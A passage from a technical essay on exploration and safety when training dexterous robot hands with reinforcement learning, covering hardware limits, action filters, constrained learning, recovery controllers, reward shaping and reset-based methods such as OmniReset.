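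Some hands hold up well. *ORCA* (2025) reports more than 2,200 scripted grasps in 2.5 hours without a breakdown. In *Dexterous Manipulation with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Zhu, Gupta and colleagues trained two low-cost hands from scratch on real hardware, taking four to seven hours for most tasks. A real hand can therefore learn by trial and error if success comes soon enough.

How soon is soon enough? If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and breaks something with probability $h$, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average, so the robot can expect about

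$$\frac{h}{p}$$

breakages before it. *RBO Hand 3* (2022) estimates that the fingers of a soft, air-driven hand last at least 300 hours and its pouch-shaped actuators at least 60. The shorter of the two waits estimated earlier for the ball task, 56 hours, is just within the life of a pouch. The longer one, 231 days, is enough to use up as many as 92 pouches or 18 fingers. The sturdier hand in *All the Feels* (2022) had five breakages in over 10,000 hours, a rate that implies about three in those 231 days. A team might accept that, particularly if repairs are as quick as for the soft hand, which takes ten minutes at most.

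### A helicopter crash and the case for caution

Exploration can destroy a machine even when a human is in control. A footnote in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2005) describes a crash in early work on autonomous helicopters. A human pilot, not a learning algorithm, was exploring the flight envelope, the range of conditions in which the aircraft can fly. The pilot moved the control sticks through their extreme ranges, which put too much strain on the rotor head, and it disintegrated in mid-air.

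The pilot stayed within the range of the control sticks, and the helicopter still broke. A robot hand can fail in the same way if its only limits are the ones its motors came with. Abbeel and Ng use the crash as an analogy to argue against algorithms that deliberately steer towards states they can't yet predict. It is not evidence of how often learning algorithms wreck machines. They add that none of the many dozens of policies they had flown to maximise reward ever jerked the helicopter like that. But each of those policies was a best attempt at flying well, so they are weak evidence about a policy that starts out moving at random.

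*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) points out that common exploration rules have no mechanism for avoiding danger. Epsilon-greedy exploration takes random actions regardless of their consequences. R-max treats untried actions as highly rewarding until experience shows otherwise, so it would lead a robot hand that had never driven its thumb into its palm to try it.

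They also warn that exploring with a consistent plan could do more harm than random noise. Correlated noise is a mild case of this. It strains the gears less but moves the palm further, so the hand is more likely to reach the ball, but also the edge of the table or a person.

### Does exploring enough guarantee destruction?

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a much stronger claim about a much more ambitious learner. Their agent must eventually act optimally in every environment that a computer program could describe. If $V^*_\nu$ is the best achievable future reward in environment $\nu$ and $V^\pi_\nu$ is what the agent's policy achieves, both given the history $h_{<t}$ so far, then for every such $\nu$, with probability 1,

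$$V^*_\nu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\nu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

The proof assumes that the environment never restarts and that the true environment gives the agent no way to get near-maximal reward forever (the No Heaven Assumption). Under these conditions, any event either happens or eventually becomes something the agent can no longer bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, then the agent is either destroyed or eventually becomes unable to bring about its destruction, which is called being incapacitated.

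To see why, suppose the agent stops trying some course of action after finitely many attempts, although the chance keeps coming up. Some computable environment matches everything the agent has seen but would give maximal reward forever after one more try. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal there. To be optimal in every computable environment, it must therefore try every course of action infinitely often. If one of them destroys the agent with probability at least $\varepsilon$ each time, its chance of surviving $n$ tries is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which goes to zero as $n$ grows.

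Very little of this applies directly to a robot in a fenced cell. The algorithms that train robot hands don't aim to be optimal in every computable environment, and a policy whose noise shrinks during training soon stops trying new things. The theorem also puts no limit on how long the agent can survive. If $\varepsilon$ is one in 10,000, the robot has a 90% chance of surviving 1,000 tries but almost no chance of surviving 100,000. Someone can also put the ball back or replace a tendon, whereas the agent in the proof can't be restarted.

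The No Heaven Assumption may not hold either, since a hand that could hold the ball at the target forever might earn the maximum reward forever. But Cohen and colleagues show that the result still applies to all known agents of this kind without the assumption.

Under Cohen and colleagues' definition, a robot is "incapacitated" if its fence and force limits make it impossible for it to destroy itself, although an engineer would consider that a good design. Their argument still applies to robots in one respect. A robot can't safely find out by experiment which actions would destroy it, so somebody has to supply that knowledge. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent that explores only by letting a mentor act, and they prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor while handing over control less and less often.

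### Limits and action filters

The first protection is to program fixed limits into the robot's controller, which cap each motor's force or current, cap the speed, and keep the hand within a set region. Halving the speed halves the force of a collision, according to the formula for peak force. To set these limits, the engineer needs to know the motor ratings, the layout of the cell and roughly how fragile the object is. The limits need no training, so they work from the first random command.

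Limits on individual commands don't prevent harm that comes from a combination of permitted commands. Two fingers can collide even when every joint is within its range, and a motor can overheat if a current that is harmless for a few seconds continues for longer. Joints also overshoot, so *Cross-Embodiment* narrowed the range of several joints on the real LEAP Hand and set the speed limit below the hardware maximum.

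An action filter, which sits between the policy and the motors, can deal with some of these combinations. The engineer writes each rule as $k(s) \le 0$. For a fingertip that must stay 1 cm above the table, $k$ is 1 cm minus the fingertip's height. The filter uses a model of the robot to work out how fast the proposed action would raise $k$, then scales back the part of the action that heads for the boundary. In a filter called ATACOM, the permitted approach speed shrinks with the remaining gap $\mu$ in proportion to

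$$e^{\beta\mu} - 1$$

which is zero at the boundary. A smaller $\beta$ slows the robot down earlier.

ATACOM also damped movement away from the boundary, so a robot that came close to a limit tended to stay there. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026) removed this damping in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They tested the change in simulation only, on two air-hockey robots and a drone that follows a target around an obstacle, with 15 random seeds per experiment. The robots learned faster than with the original filter and generally performed better at the end of training. Violations stayed close to zero with both filters, though the new one allowed more early on. The larger air-hockey arm also slightly exceeded its limits when it moved fast, because the filter's model left out motor torques and the low-level controller.

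That last result is typical of how filters fail, because they depend on an accurate model. This one needs a formula for every constraint and for how commands move the robot. With a hand, the filter also can't simply forbid contact, because the hand has to touch the ball. The force of a touch depends on the ball's position and stiffness, which the model may not include.

Existing filters for arms and hands cover narrower cases. *X-Safe* (2026) offers a probabilistic guarantee that a robot arm won't collide with anything if its surroundings hardly move, so it doesn't cover a person reaching in. *Kilohertz-Safe* (2026) keeps a robot hand's fingers from colliding with each other while the hand copies a human operator's movements, but not while it explores.

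### Learning under a cost limit

Sometimes an engineer can't model the danger but can measure it when it occurs. Constrained optimisation gives each step a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, and the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest return among those that keep the cost low. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MDPO*, do this for robot hands with two limits at once:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\right] \le C \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_t] \le D \;\text{ for every } t$$

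The limit is $C = 35$ for a whole episode and $D = 1$ for any single step. The single-step limit is there because one hard blow adds little to an episode's total.

A separate limit for every step is awkward to optimise, so MDPO tracks the highest cost so far in the episode and counts only the amount by which each new cost exceeds it. If the costs are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9, the counted amounts are 0.2, 0.3, 0 and 0.4, which add up to 0.9, the highest cost in the episode. Each round of training first improves the policy for reward alone, then adjusts it to lower both kinds of cost while changing it as little as possible.

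Zhou and colleagues compared MDPO with three other constrained methods on five simulated tasks, with three random seeds each. MDPO generally kept the episode cost near or below the limit, with similar or better success rates, and its lead was clearest on grasping. The researchers also ran a grasping policy on a real arm and hand but report no success rate, so all the evidence for safety comes from simulation.

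The limits are less strict than they look in the formula. MDPO takes the highest cost in each episode and compares the 95th percentile of those values with the per-step limit, so it treats the limit as met even if one episode in twenty exceeds it (ten in a batch of 200). A bigger problem on hardware is that the policy learns which actions are costly by taking them, so the method protects the robot least early in training, when its movements are most random.

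A constrained method may not protect the robot even at the end of training. *SafeExplorer* (Daneshmand, Khadiv and colleagues, 2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1, using an established constrained method with a limit of 0.05 falls per episode. The robot settled at 0.96 falls per episode. It fell 37,364 times over all of training, compared with 17,458 times under PPO with no safety limit.

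### Recovery controllers and emergency stops

SafeExplorer relies on a recovery controller, a second policy that takes over when the robot leaves a safe region and steers it back. For a walking robot, this region contains every state close enough to standing upright. The region starts small and grows during training.

The difficulty is that some of the recorded actions are then not the learner's own. If PPO treats them as its own, it gets the gradient wrong. Daneshmand and colleagues prove that the correct gradient for the combined behaviour simply leaves those steps out of the sum:

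$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\Big(\sum_{t:\, s_t \text{ in safe region}} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big) R\right]$$

The return $R$ still covers the whole episode, so it penalizes the policy for entering states that require recovery, even though another controller performs the recovery. A separate term trains the policy to copy the recovery controller, but only in successful recoveries.

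They tested SafeExplorer on three simulated walking robots, with ten seeds each. HalfCheetah is a flat two-legged runner and Ant has four legs.

| Simulated robot | Falls with PPO | Falls with SafeExplorer | Reduction | Reduction if falls in training the recovery controller count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,899 | 15 | 255× | 21.3× |
| Ant | 37,600 | 866 | 43× | 2.0× |
| Go1 | 17,458 | 830 | 21× | 2.8× |

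A robot that learns to recover also falls while learning, so the last column matters most to anyone who doesn't already have a recovery controller. If the robot can learn to recover in simulation, the larger reductions apply instead. SafeExplorer earned more reward than the constrained methods on all three robots, but it had clearly fewer falls only on Go1.

A recovery controller needs a safe state to return to, a way to measure the distance from it, and enough time to act. It fails if it takes over too late or is poor at recovering. On Ant, a simulated walker, only 70 to 91% of recoveries succeeded. On another simulated walker, poor recovery controllers led to about three times as many falls as PPO alone. Daneshmand and colleagues recommend testing the controller before relying on it.

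They didn't test a hand, and it's unclear what a hand's equivalent of standing upright would be. Opening the fingers drops a held ball, and closing them may crush it. A person can judge which movements are safe. In *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an operator took over a 16-joint hand whenever it was about to drop the object or leave its workspace.

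The last resort is an emergency stop, which needs no model of the task, only a person or sensor that detects the danger in time. In the half second a person might take to press the button, a hand moving at 1 m/s travels 50 cm. Stopping can also cause harm. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, where suddenly doing nothing is unsafe.

### When people are near

The main international safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. The first part, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot alone, which it treats as an incomplete machine. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025) covers the finished application and the cell around it, including the gripper or hand and the object it handles. Part 1 excludes consumer, medical and healthcare robots, and service robots in places open to the public, so it does not cover a hand that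 learns in somebody's kitchen.

According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, Part 2 now contains the rules for robots that share a space with people, which used to be in a separate document. It recognises three ways of working together:

- Hand-guided control: a person leads the robot directly.
- Speed and separation monitoring: the robot slows down or stops as someone approaches.
- Power and force limiting: the robot may touch a person, but only with limited force.

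For a robot that explores at random, monitoring its distance from people is probably the most practical of these, since the robot can move freely whenever nobody is close. The minimum distance has to allow for the time the robot takes to stop. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s and the system needs half a second to detect them and halt the arm, the minimum distance must include the 80 cm the person covers in that time plus the distance the arm itself travels.

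The new edition also sorts robots into two classes by mass, maximum force and speed, as the component maker IDEC explains. Class I is for very weak robots that pose no significant hazard, and their safety controls need only meet a lower standard of reliability. Most industrial robots are in Class II. The risk assessment has to cover a robot hand and its arm together, because the arm can hit someone hard even if the hand is small.

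### When limits block the goal

Tight limits can keep the robot from ever succeeding. A rule that holds the fingertips 10 cm above the table keeps them from hitting it, but also from touching a ball 7 cm across that rests on it. A milder limit can make success so rare that the robot is likely to break more often before it first succeeds. Suppose a speed limit cuts the chance of a breakage from one in 10,000 attempts to one in 100,000, but the slower hand seldom finishes in time, so its chance of success falls from one in 1,000 to one in 50,000. The expected number of breakages before the first success, $h/p$, then rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

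This calculation applies only to damage that money can repair. No success rate justifies a higher chance of injuring someone, so the limits that protect people have to stay, regardless of how they affect $p$.

Magliano and colleagues found that safety limits reduced performance on some tasks and improved it on others. On the drone task and one version of air hockey, an unconstrained learner outperformed the safe one by breaking the rules, which suggests that the policy with the highest reward lay outside the limits. With the larger air-hockey arm, the unconstrained learner failed to learn the task, whereas the learners with a filter succeeded. Limits can rule out many useless movements along with the dangerous ones, which raises $p$.

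An engineer can repeat the simulated test of the untrained policy with the limits switched on to find out which case applies. If the fingers occasionally touched the ball without the limits but no longer do, either the limits that protect only the hardware are too tight or the hand needs a better way to reach the ball than random noise.

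## Making exploration easier without demonstrations

To demonstrate a task to a robot hand, a person has to control all of its joints at once. *Towards Human-level Dexterity via Robot Learning* (Khandate, 2025) describes manipulation with several fingers as extremely difficult both to demonstrate and to explore. Before recording demonstrations, an engineer should check whether changing the reward, the stored experience or the starting states would produce the first successes. Correlated noise may also help, but it is unlikely to be enough alone on a long task.

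### Shaped rewards that leave the goal alone

A shaped reward, which gives credit for partial progress, is the obvious first thing to try. *GenDexHand* (2025), a project that generates simulated tasks for robot hands, notes that carefully designed rewards have been enough for short tasks, such as turning an object in the hand or grasping it and putting it down. The risk is that the robot can earn more reward by staying partway through the task than by finishing it.

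Potential-based shaping, which adds $\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)$ to every reward, removes that risk. The state-scoring function $\phi$ is called the potential. To see why this leaves the best policy unchanged, reduce the ball task to three states: the ball is on the table, in the hand or at the target. Delivering the ball earns 1 and ends the episode, nothing else earns anything, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. Set $\phi$ to 0.5 when the ball is in the hand and to 0 in the other two states. (The target gets 0 because the episode ends there and the goal reward already pays for it.) The rewards are now:

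- for grasping the ball, 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = +0.45
- for holding it one more step, 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.5 = −0.05
- for dropping it, 0 − 0.5 = −0.5
- for delivering it, 1 + 0 − 0.5 = +0.5

Grasping and then delivering is worth 0.45 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same as without shaping. Grasping and then holding on forever is worth 0, because the initial 0.45 is cancelled by endless small penalties that add up to 0.45. The table compares this with two bonuses that an engineer might write without thinking about potentials.

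| Behaviour, starting from the table | Goal only | Potential-based | Plus 0.5 per step in the hand | Plus 0.5 per grasp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp, then deliver | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Grasp, then hold forever | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Grasp and drop, over and over | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.6 |

If the robot gets a bonus for every step the ball is in its hand, the best policy is to keep holding the ball and never deliver it, while a bonus for every grasp leads the best policy to pick the ball up and drop it over and over.

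The same cancellation happens with any number of states. Over an episode of $T$ steps, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so that

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

A policy can't change $\phi(s_0)$, because the robot hasn't acted yet, but it can influence $\phi(s_T)$. The engineer should therefore set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, including when time runs out. Otherwise a hand that is still holding the ball at the last step keeps a small bonus.

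The drawback of this guarantee is that a hand that lifts the ball and drops it just before the end earns about the same total as one that never touched it, although the first attempt was much better. *Beyond Pixels* reports that this makes training unstable because the critic can't give credit for partial success. Its method divides progress into levels and locks in each level the robot reaches, so a late drop doesn't erase it.

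The rule that ends an episode can also create wrong stopping points. In *Dr. Grasp-RL*, Xu, Sun and Zou (2026) train a simulated 12-joint hand to lift objects, with a reward proportional to the object's height, up to 1 per step at 20 cm. An episode ends in success once the hand has kept the object at least 18 cm up for more than two seconds. On its own, this rule would make success less rewarding than holding the object slightly too low. With 15 seconds left, at ten steps a second and a discount of 0.99, two seconds at 20 cm would yield a total reward of about 18 before the episode ended, while holding the object at 17 cm until time ran out would yield about 66. Xu and colleagues avoid the problem by giving the hand the full reward for all the remaining steps when it succeeds.

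When a shaped reward is failing, the return usually keeps rising while the number of successes stays flat. An engineer can look for the fault before training by using the reward to score one recorded failure and one recorded success. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *RARM* for reward models that estimate progress from video. On a pair of attempts at folding cloth, four existing models gave the failure between 82% and 97% as much reward as the success. The team's own model, which gives no reward when the robot's video is a poor match for a reference video, gave the failure 50% as much. Without that safeguard, the same model gave the failure almost twice as much reward as the success. One pair of attempts can't rank the models, but a reward that barely separates failure from success is a poor guide for training.

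### Hindsight relabelling

Hindsight experience replay, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017, keeps the goal-only reward but changes the stored experience. After a failed episode, the algorithm stores the steps again with a different target, chosen from the places the ball reached later in that episode. It then recomputes the rewards, so the failed episode counts as a successful attempt at the new target.

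This suits pushing tasks. If the target is 20 cm to the right and the hand knocks the ball 12 cm to the left, the episode fails for the original target but is a good example of how to move a ball 12 cm to the left. The policy and the critic both receive the target as an input, so after many such examples they can relate pushes to where the ball ends up, and the policy can start to push the ball toward a given target.

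Lifting is different, because a hand that never grasps the ball never produces a target in the air. In the count imagined earlier, 100,000 random tries produced 2,000 touches and 4 lifts. In the 98,000 tries without a touch, the ball stays put, so the new target is where it already lies. Every step then earns 0 whatever the hand does, and the hand learns as little from a batch of these episodes as from a batch of failures. Most of the touches help it learn to push the ball along the table, and only four episodes contain any information about lifting. Andrychowicz and colleagues used a gripper, which is much easier to close on an object than a hand, and still started half of their pick-and-place training episodes with the box already grasped.

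Relabelling takes little computing time, but it needs a replay buffer, so it doesn't fit PPO, which learns only from fresh attempts. Any loophole in the success rule also applies to the relabelled attempts. If the rule checks only the ball's position, a ball knocked flying by the hand counts as a success for every point it passes through. The simplest check is to plot the heights of the relabelled targets. If nearly all of them are at table height, relabelling will not teach the hand to lift.

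### Novelty bonuses

A novelty bonus pays the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. One common form counts visits,

$$r_t + \frac{\beta}{\sqrt{N(s_t)}}$$

where $N(s)$ is the number of visits to state $s$ so far and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. Since a hand almost never returns to exactly the same state, the algorithm has to group similar states before it counts them. Another form trains a network to predict the next state and pays the robot in proportion to the network's error.

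Count bonuses and prediction bonuses can both reward a robot hand for the wrong things. A ball bouncing off the table and rolling away is new and hard to predict, so the hand may get a larger bonus for dropping it than for holding it still. Impacts are among the hardest events to predict, so a prediction bonus can reward the hand for hitting the table. A count bonus rewards any untried posture, even a harmful one. Neither formula includes a term for damage. The prediction bonus also persists for as long as the network can't learn to predict something, and a flickering sensor is enough to sustain it.

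If the novelty bonus stays high while the milestones (touching, lifting, carrying) stop improving, the robot is probably being rewarded for novelty unrelated to the task. On a real hand, rising contact forces are a reason to stop at once. Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* that the added complexity makes these methods hard to scale up.

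### Starting closer to the goal

In a simulator, an episode can start from any state, even with the ball already in the hand. In the earlier estimate, a hand that completed each of the ball task's five stages one time in ten needed 100,000 tries on average for its first success. If it starts with the ball beside the target, it needs ten on average. Once it has learned that stage, it can start one stage earlier and succeed after about ten more. The tries for each stage add instead of multiplying, so the total is about 50. Real learning takes far more attempts than a first success does, but the potential savings are large.

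The difficulty is finding starting states that are both useful and physically possible. *Gen2Dex* (2026) takes them from generated videos of hands manipulating objects. It solved 9 of 10 simulated tasks when it corrected the poses from the videos and worked backwards from the end of each task, and 2 of 10 when every episode started at the beginning. With uncorrected poses it solved none, because in most of them the hand overlapped the object and the simulation became unstable.

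A program can also find starting states by searching for them. Khandate, Saidi and colleagues (2024), in *R×R*, do this for a hand with five fingers and 15 joints that turns an object while holding it only by the fingertips. Almost any random action drops the object. Their search builds a tree of states in which the hand has a firm hold, starting from one such state:

1. Pick a random combination of joint angles and object position.
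2. Find the state in the tree that is closest to it.
3. Restore that state in the simulator and try a number of random actions from it.
4. Discard every action after which the object falls within two seconds.
5. Of the remaining results, add the one closest to the random combination to the tree.

The search still uses random actions, but it saves the states that lucky actions reach and can continue from any of them. Ordinary exploration has to repeat the whole sequence of lucky actions in every episode. The random combinations also make the tree grow outwards, because the saved state closest to each combination tends to lie at the tree's edge. The search worked even with a single random action per round.

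The tree contains positions the hand can reach, but it doesn't provide a policy that can cope with a slipping finger. Reinforcement learning trains that policy, starting its episodes from states in the tree. The table shows which starting states led to a policy that could keep turning the object in simulation.

| Starting states | Sphere, cube, cylinder | Elongated blocks | L and U shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
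| Tree search | learned | learned | learned |
| Random stable grasps | learned | learned, less well | failed |
| One fixed grasp | learned | failed | failed |
| One fixed grasp, gravity increased gradually | learned | failed | failed |
| States the policy had visited itself | failed | failed | failed |

Khandate and colleagues also trained policies to copy the movements between neighbouring states in the tree. This sped up learning when episodes started from the tree's states, but made little difference when they started from a fixed grasp. The policies worked on a real hand, which rotated a cylinder a median of five full turns before dropping it, and an L-shaped block one and a half.

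The cost is mostly simulation. Reliable training took a tree of about 100,000 states, and the two-second check adds 1,000 simulator steps to each tested action. An earlier version, described by Khandate, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *Sampling-based Exploration for Reinforcement Learning of Dexterous Manipulation*, replaces the simulator with geometry. It keeps at least three fingers on the object and allows only movements that satisfy

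$$J\,\Delta q = G\,\Delta p$$

Here $\Delta q$ is the change in joint angles, $\Delta p$ is the change in the object's position and orientation, and the matrices $J$ and $G$ convert these into movements of the fingertips and of the points they touch. The equation requires the fingertips and these points to move together. A second test checks that the fingers can press on the object without pushing it away. This is faster, but some of the movements it accepts may be physically impossible, and reinforcement learning has to find alternatives to them.

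The turning task rewarded rotation speed at every step, so the table shows that good starting states help with a hard search problem, but not that they are enough when the robot is rewarded only for reaching the goal. Signs of a failing search are a tree that stops spreading, or a policy that succeeds from the tree's states but not from the real task's starting states.

### OmniReset

OmniReset, the system that Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues published in March 2026, doesn't search at all. The user names the object to move, its possible final positions and the area where the robot may work. The program then generates four kinds of starting state:

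- **Reaching.** The object lies anywhere on the table, and the gripper is anywhere in the work area.
- **Near the object.** The object lies on the table, with the gripper, open or closed, close to one of 1,000 grasp points that the program computed in advance.
- **Grasped.** The gripper holds the object somewhere in the air.
- **Near the goal.** The object is at or close to its final position, for example halfway into a hole, and the gripper is next to it. The program finds these positions by placing the object at the goal and dislodging it with small random forces.

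The program throws out any state in which objects overlap or the scene doesn't settle. Training draws at random from the rest, without gradually increasing the difficulty. PPO is the only learning algorithm, and it runs on more than 64,000 simulated copies of the task, about eight times the typical number for robot hands. With fewer copies, the policy learned to finish the task from near the goal but struggled to do the whole task.

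The simulated tasks included putting a peg in a hole, screwing a leg into a table and fitting a drawer into its box. Yin and colleagues compared OmniReset with three methods that use demonstrations. One adds a behaviour-cloning term to PPO, another rewards the robot for following a demonstration, and the third chooses starting states from the demonstrations according to how often the policy succeeds from them. Each method received 100 demonstrations recorded from OmniReset's own finished policy. The three methods made some progress when the object always started within a small patch and the goal never moved, but they struggled on the full range of starting positions, where OmniReset consistently reached high success rates.

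This is strong evidence that varied starting states can matter more than a modest number of good demonstrations. But it doesn't show that demonstrations are useless, because none of the three methods trained from OmniReset's full set of starting states. The one with the behaviour-cloning term, for example, always started from the "reaching" states. Yin and colleagues expect that demonstrations would speed up their method.

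The results on a real robot are much weaker. The simulated policy receives exact object positions, so the team trained a second policy to copy its actions from camera images, using 10,000 simulated attempts. On the real peg task, this camera policy succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 4% for a policy trained to imitate 100 demonstrations. The team later recorded 80,000 simulated attempts, which clearly improved performance on the real robot, but even in simulation the camera policy succeeded only about half the time.

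The project's web page, *OmniReset* (2026), describes the method as "No demos, no reward shaping, just RL." The claim about demonstrations is true in the sense that matters most for cost, since nobody recorded the task and the camera policy ran on the real robot without further training there. However, the camera policy learned by copying a program's recordings of another controller, which are demonstrations in the sense used here.

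The claim about reward shaping isn't literally true. Leaving out the penalties, the reward at each step is

$$\mathbf{1}[\text{success}] + 0.1\Big(1 - \tanh\frac{d}{\sigma}\Big) + 0.05\Big(e^{-x/\sigma} + e^{-\theta/\sigma}\Big)$$

where $d$ is the distance from gripper to object, $x$ and $\theta$ are the object's errors in position and angle, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly each term fades. The last two terms pay for partial progress, and they don't have the potential-based form. They are small, though. A robot that hovers just short of the goal earns at most 0.2 per step, compared with up to 1.2 for success, and the same weights served for every task. Yin and colleagues found that moderate changes to the weights made little difference. That makes it plausible that the starting states do most of the work, but it doesn't show that the method would succeed with the success term alone.

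The biggest reservation about applying OmniReset to a dexterous hand is that its robot uses a simple gripper. The gripper's two fingers open or close on a single command, so a program can easily list a thousand workable grasps. OmniReset's "grasped" states then give the policy the solution to what would be the hardest stage for a hand. For a hand with 24 joints, someone would first have to solve the problem of generating grasps.

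### From grippers to hands

Recent programs for generating grasps seem good enough to make exploration easier without demonstrations. Xu and colleagues used one to produce 9,036 grasps of 418 objects. Training starts from states near these grasps, then from states with the fingers half open, then with the fingers fully open and the hand drawn back, and finally with the objects in new positions. The most important stages add harder starts only when the success rate on the current ones reaches 60% or 70%.

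In simulation, the finished policy lifted 97% of the training objects and 92% of about 5,000 new ones. With grasps from a worse generator, the success rates were 67% and 54%, and with no grasps they were 11% and 10%. Much of the difficulty of exploration has therefore moved to generating good grasps. This is worthwhile when a generator exists for the hand being used, but given the drop from 97% to 67%, it makes sense to inspect the grasps before blaming the learning algorithm for poor results.

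In *Dex-One2Many*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) use generated grasps with a 20-joint hand, but rely on a video of a person to determine what the task involves. A vision-language model divides the video into stages, such as "hand holds brush" and "toy is in dustpan", and the program generates starting states for each stage. The policy trains entirely in simulation, with rewards for progress within each stage. On a real hand, it succeeded in 60 to 85% of attempts, depending on the task, with objects and goals in positions that the video hadn't shown. The two earlier methods they tested succeeded in at most 15%. One video is much easier to collect than a set of demonstrations with joint commands, so it's a sensible compromise when nobody can specify the stages by hand.

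For the ball task, the first thing to try is probably a grasp generator and a simulator, with starting states spread over all five stages. This needs an accurate model of the hand and the ball, and a lot of computing. OmniReset's first round of training alone took 8 to 24 hours per task on four data-centre graphics processors. If the policy often succeeds from late starting states but never from the table, some stage in between lacks starting states, and the engineer can find it by measuring success from each kind of state separately.

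### Exploring in simulation as a safety measure

Moving exploration into a simulator keeps the most dangerous part of training off the hardware. By the earlier formula, $h/p$, an untrained hand that breaks something once in 10,000 attempts and succeeds once in 100,000 would average ten breakages before its first success. A policy that starts on the hardware with a 25% success rate would average 0.0004 breakages, if its attempts are no more likely to break something. It can also run without exploration noise, which reduces wear on the gears.

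A simulated motor doesn't overheat unless somebody has modelled heat, and a simulated tendon usually doesn't fray. Training doesn't discourage harmful behaviour that leaves the reward unchanged, and the policy may come to depend on it. One OmniReset policy learned to turn the peg round by dropping it above the hole and catching it. This worked in simulation but needed timing that the real gripper couldn't match. The team trained several policies from different random starting points, added noise to their actions and kept the one that performed best under it.

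The team also made several changes to protect the robot. They halved the range of the wrist joints in simulation so that the policy wouldn't run into the real joint limits, and surrounded the wrist camera with an invisible buffer to discourage movements that might hit it. To keep the gripper from pressing too hard, they reduced vertical movements to a tenth of their original scale. They had to do this gradually during training, because just cutting off large actions could make learning collapse. Limits on motor torque also made learning worse, so the team applied them only on the real robot.

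Lee and colleagues put the limits in a separate controller between the policy and the joints. An operator can lower the maximum joint speed or add rules against collisions without retraining the policy. They describe a case where this prevented a hardware failure, but their results are missing an experiment that a failure kept them from running.

Published success rates can omit rough handling that simulation failed to rule out. In the OmniReset tests, adhesive strips held the peg hole and the tabletop in place. When the robot pushed hard enough to tear one of them loose, the evaluation excluded that attempt from the success rate. Anyone deciding whether such a policy is safe near fragile objects or people would want to know how often this happened.

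## What demonstrations provide and where copying them fails

Training without demonstrations still requires examples of success, such as generated grasps or objects placed at the goal. A person can supply such examples by doing the task. Theory explains why these demonstrations can replace a search that would otherwise take years, and why a policy that only copies them tends to drift off course.

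### Learning from a teacher without deliberate exploration

Abbeel and Ng, who used a helicopter crash to argue against deliberate exploration, proposed an alternative in the same 2005 paper. It starts with a teacher, who can be a person or another controller:

1. The teacher performs the task several times. Record every state and action, and average the teacher's total reward.
2. Fit a model to all the recordings so far. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action.
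3. Find a policy that is close to the best possible one according to the model.
4. Run this policy several times on the real robot, again recording everything and averaging the total reward.
5. If the average is within a chosen margin of the teacher's, stop. Otherwise add the new recordings to the data and go back to step 2.

The robot never acts just to gather information, since each policy is the best attempt the current model allows. Engineers already do something similar by hand when a controller works in simulation but fails on the machine. They adjust the simulator until it reproduces the failure.

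The proof that this works relies on the Simulation Lemma, which limits how far a model can misjudge a policy. Suppose that for some set of states and actions, the probabilities the model gives for the next state are off by at most $\varepsilon$ in total. Suppose also that the policy stays within this set for a whole episode with probability at least $1-\eta$. If $U$ is the policy's average total reward on the robot and $\hat U$ is its average total reward in the model, then

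$$|U - \hat U| \le H^2 \varepsilon R_{\max} + \eta H R_{\max}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps and $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. The first term has $H^2$ in it because the model gets $H$ chances to go wrong, each with probability $\varepsilon$, and one mistake can spoil the reward for up to $H$ steps.

Suppose the ball task lasts 200 steps, with a reward of 1 for each step the ball is at the target. The lemma then guarantees an estimate within 10 of the true total reward, or 5% of the maximum, if $\varepsilon$ is at most one in 8,000 and the policy leaves the well-modelled set in at most one episode in 40. This standard is demanding, but it applies only to the states this policy visits, and the model can be badly wrong about the rest.

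Suppose a policy fails in step 4. The model predicted that it would do about as well as the teacher or better, because step 3 could have chosen the teacher's own policy. Its prediction for the teacher is accurate, because it has plenty of data on the states the teacher visits, so it must have overestimated the new policy. By the lemma, that can happen only if the policy often reaches states that the model predicts badly. The robot records what happens in those states, and the model improves. Each combination of state and action needs only a limited number of visits before the predictions are accurate, so with finitely many combinations the failures eventually stop.

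With $S$ states, $A$ actions, a margin of $\alpha$ and rewards of at most 1, the number of failed policies is at most about

$$\frac{H^5 S^3 A}{\alpha^3}$$

times a constant and a logarithm. If the number of steps doubles, this grows 32-fold, whereas the $A^H$ episodes that random exploration needs on a chain are squared. As an actual count, the bound is useless. For 5 steps, 10 states, 4 actions and a margin of 0.5, it allows about four trillion failed policies (at 95% confidence), although purely random choices would get five steps right once in 1,024 tries. It only shows that the cost doesn't explode as tasks get longer.

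### How far the theorem reaches

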